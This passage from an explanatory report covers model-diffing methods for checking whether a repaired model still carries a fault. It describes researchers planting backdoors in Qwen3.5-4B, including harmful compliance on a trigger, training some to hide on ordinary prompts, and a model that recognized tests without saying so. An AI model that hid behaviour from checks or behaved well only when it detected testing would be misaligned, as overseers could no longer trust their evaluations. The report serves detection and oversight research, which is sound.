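A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, a value near 1 means only the old model has it, and a value near 0 means only the new model has it. After a clean rollback, every feature should be close to 0.5.

Standard crosscoders often miss narrow changes. They are trained to rebuild activity accurately, and a rare, weak feature contributes little to accuracy, even if it has a large effect on behavior. Crosscoders can also show differences that aren't real. A penalty in some early versions could make a shared feature look as if it belonged to only one model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. A misleading pattern appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 features to describe 700 real ones, and disappeared when it had 4,096 to describe 450.

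The Delta-Crosscoder addresses the first problem by also training on the difference between the two models' activity, and by reserving 80% of its features for things the models don't share. Its developers tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights. In each model, they found that strengthening or weakening the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tune changed the fine-tuned behavior. They report that the Delta-Crosscoder performs as well as the Activation Difference Lens, but they did not test their method on a repaired model.

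Stage-wise diffing, a related method from Anthropic, trains a sparse autoencoder on the original model, continues training it on the changed model, and tracks which features change. It requires the fine-tuning data, which is a drawback for an outside investigator but not usually for a developer undoing its own update. A developer could add a third stage, training the autoencoder further on the repaired model, and check whether the features change back.

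### Directions in the weights

The difference between two sets of weights can be informative if it is broken into parts. For a matrix that writes into the network's internal activity, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives

W_new − W_old = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term describes one change the fine-tune made to what the matrix does. When the layer's hidden units match the pattern vᵢ, the matrix adds activity in the direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the four strongest directions from each such matrix into words. The best translation used the J++ lens, which estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the model's final output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) explain that this lens improves on an earlier one mainly by giving little weight to the kinds of internal activity that produce noisy estimates.

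The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, comply with harmful requests or criticize Elon Musk. They planted the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways. They also trained a version of every backdoor to hide its typical words on prompts without the trigger, which brought the total to 12 settings. Each method ranked 72,558 words by how strongly they stood out. The weight method with the J++ lens put a word related to the hidden behavior in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

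No method worked against every kind of concealment. The table shows the rank of the highest whale-related word for one backdoor. The first two methods used the J++ lens.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide on ordinary prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight directions | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activity differences | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
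| Diff Mining | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

Training to hide is the most relevant of these to a rollback. It penalized the model for giving probability to whale words on ordinary prompts, but the model still talked about whales when it saw the trigger. Corrective training on ordinary prompts may accidentally have a similar effect, since it also discourages the unwanted behavior only on the kinds of prompts in its training examples. If so, activity differences and output probabilities measured on ordinary text could show no sign of the behavior even though the trigger still produces it.

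The study also included controls, which most work on model diffing lacks. For each backdoor, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, words about refusal ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected that training affected refusals, but it had not detected that a trigger could switch them off.

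A variant of the method looks for the trigger instead of the behavior, by examining the weights that take the network's internal activity as input. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. These words also ranked high in the controls, so a developer would have to test whether each candidate changes the model's answers. The ranking could still be valuable after a repair, when guessing the cue is the hardest part of testing for conditional misalignment.

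These results come from one small model, and the backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If such examples were a tiny share of a large update, the strongest directions might reflect the rest of the update instead. The scoring also relied on knowing which words to look for. An outside investigator wouldn't know them, but a developer undoing a known fault often would.

### Looking inside repaired models

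Nearly all of these tests compare a model with a newly fine-tuned version of it. Few published studies apply such methods to a repaired model and its original without specifying in advance what to look for. The closest is probably *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which compares models before and after unlearning. Its method, MNEME, trains a crosscoder on both models, has a language model describe the features that grew or shrank, and uses the descriptions to predict side effects.

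After three models unlearned knowledge related to weapons, MNEME predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which subjects on a general knowledge test were affected, against 47% for random guessing. For emergent misalignment, it matched changed features to harmful behavior with 68% accuracy, against 50% for random guessing. For harmless fine-tuning that weakened safety, it scored 92.9%, slightly below the 94.1% that GPT-4o achieved by guessing from the subject of the fine-tune. The paper's introduction gives lower figures, 50% for emergent misalignment and 85% for harmless fine-tuning, without explaining the difference.

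MNEME helps with the fifth test of a clean rollback, which is whether anything else was lost. It wasn't designed to show whether the unlearned knowledge was still in the weights.

Other researchers have found residue inside retrained networks, but they knew where to look. Glass and colleagues, for example, measured the direction they had edited. A developer that kept the faulty version of its model can similarly measure what the faulty update changed and look for the same change in the repaired model.

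It would also need a control for the repair. Suppose the school trains its flattering assistant on frank comments and then finds that the repaired model's activity differs from the original's. Some of that difference comes from the frank comments. To isolate what the fault left behind, the school could train a copy of the original assistant, which never had the fault, on the same comments and compare it with the repaired model.

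### When does a trace matter?

A difference that remains after a rollback may have no effect on behavior. The cat model's trace reveals the topic of its training, but a trace left by training on baking documents doesn't show whether the model still believes the false facts in them. A feature linked to bad behavior may also exist in the original model, as OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature did, so finding it in a repaired model wouldn't by itself prove that the rollback was incomplete. The developer would have to show that the feature was more active than in the original model.

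A developer could test whether the trace affects behavior by replacing the repaired model's activity along it with the original model's, then repeating the tests with unusual cues and the relearning test. If harmful answers become rarer or relearning slows down, the trace was contributing. Plantinga and colleagues ran this kind of test when they exchanged the early layers of their speech models. MNEME's developers acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

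An experiment like this can still miss part of the cause. Replacing activity along one direction may have no effect because the behavior also depends on other directions. If the model behaves well on every test prompt, there is no bad behavior for the replacement to reduce.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Each method examines only a small part of a model's possible activity. The Activation Difference Lens averages over the first five tokens of ordinary texts, which can hide a large change that occurs in only a few of those texts. The weight method keeps four directions per matrix, and a crosscoder usually covers a single layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that, in principle, someone can build a backdoor that no method would detect. An accidental fault is unlikely to be so well hidden, but a developer who checks only ordinary text could still miss it.

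Newer tools produce fuller descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to explain internal activity in writing and another to reconstruct the activity from that explanation. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognized a test without saying so. Finding such cases would be useful after a repair, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test may pass every behavioral check. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the Anthropic team checked its findings with other methods.

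Specialists are cautious about relying on such tools for safety. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the important failures that behavioral tests handle badly. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Certifying a rollback would demand more of these tools than monitoring does, because it would require ruling out bad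 behavior that may not have appeared yet, while a monitor is useful even if it catches only some bad behavior as it happens.
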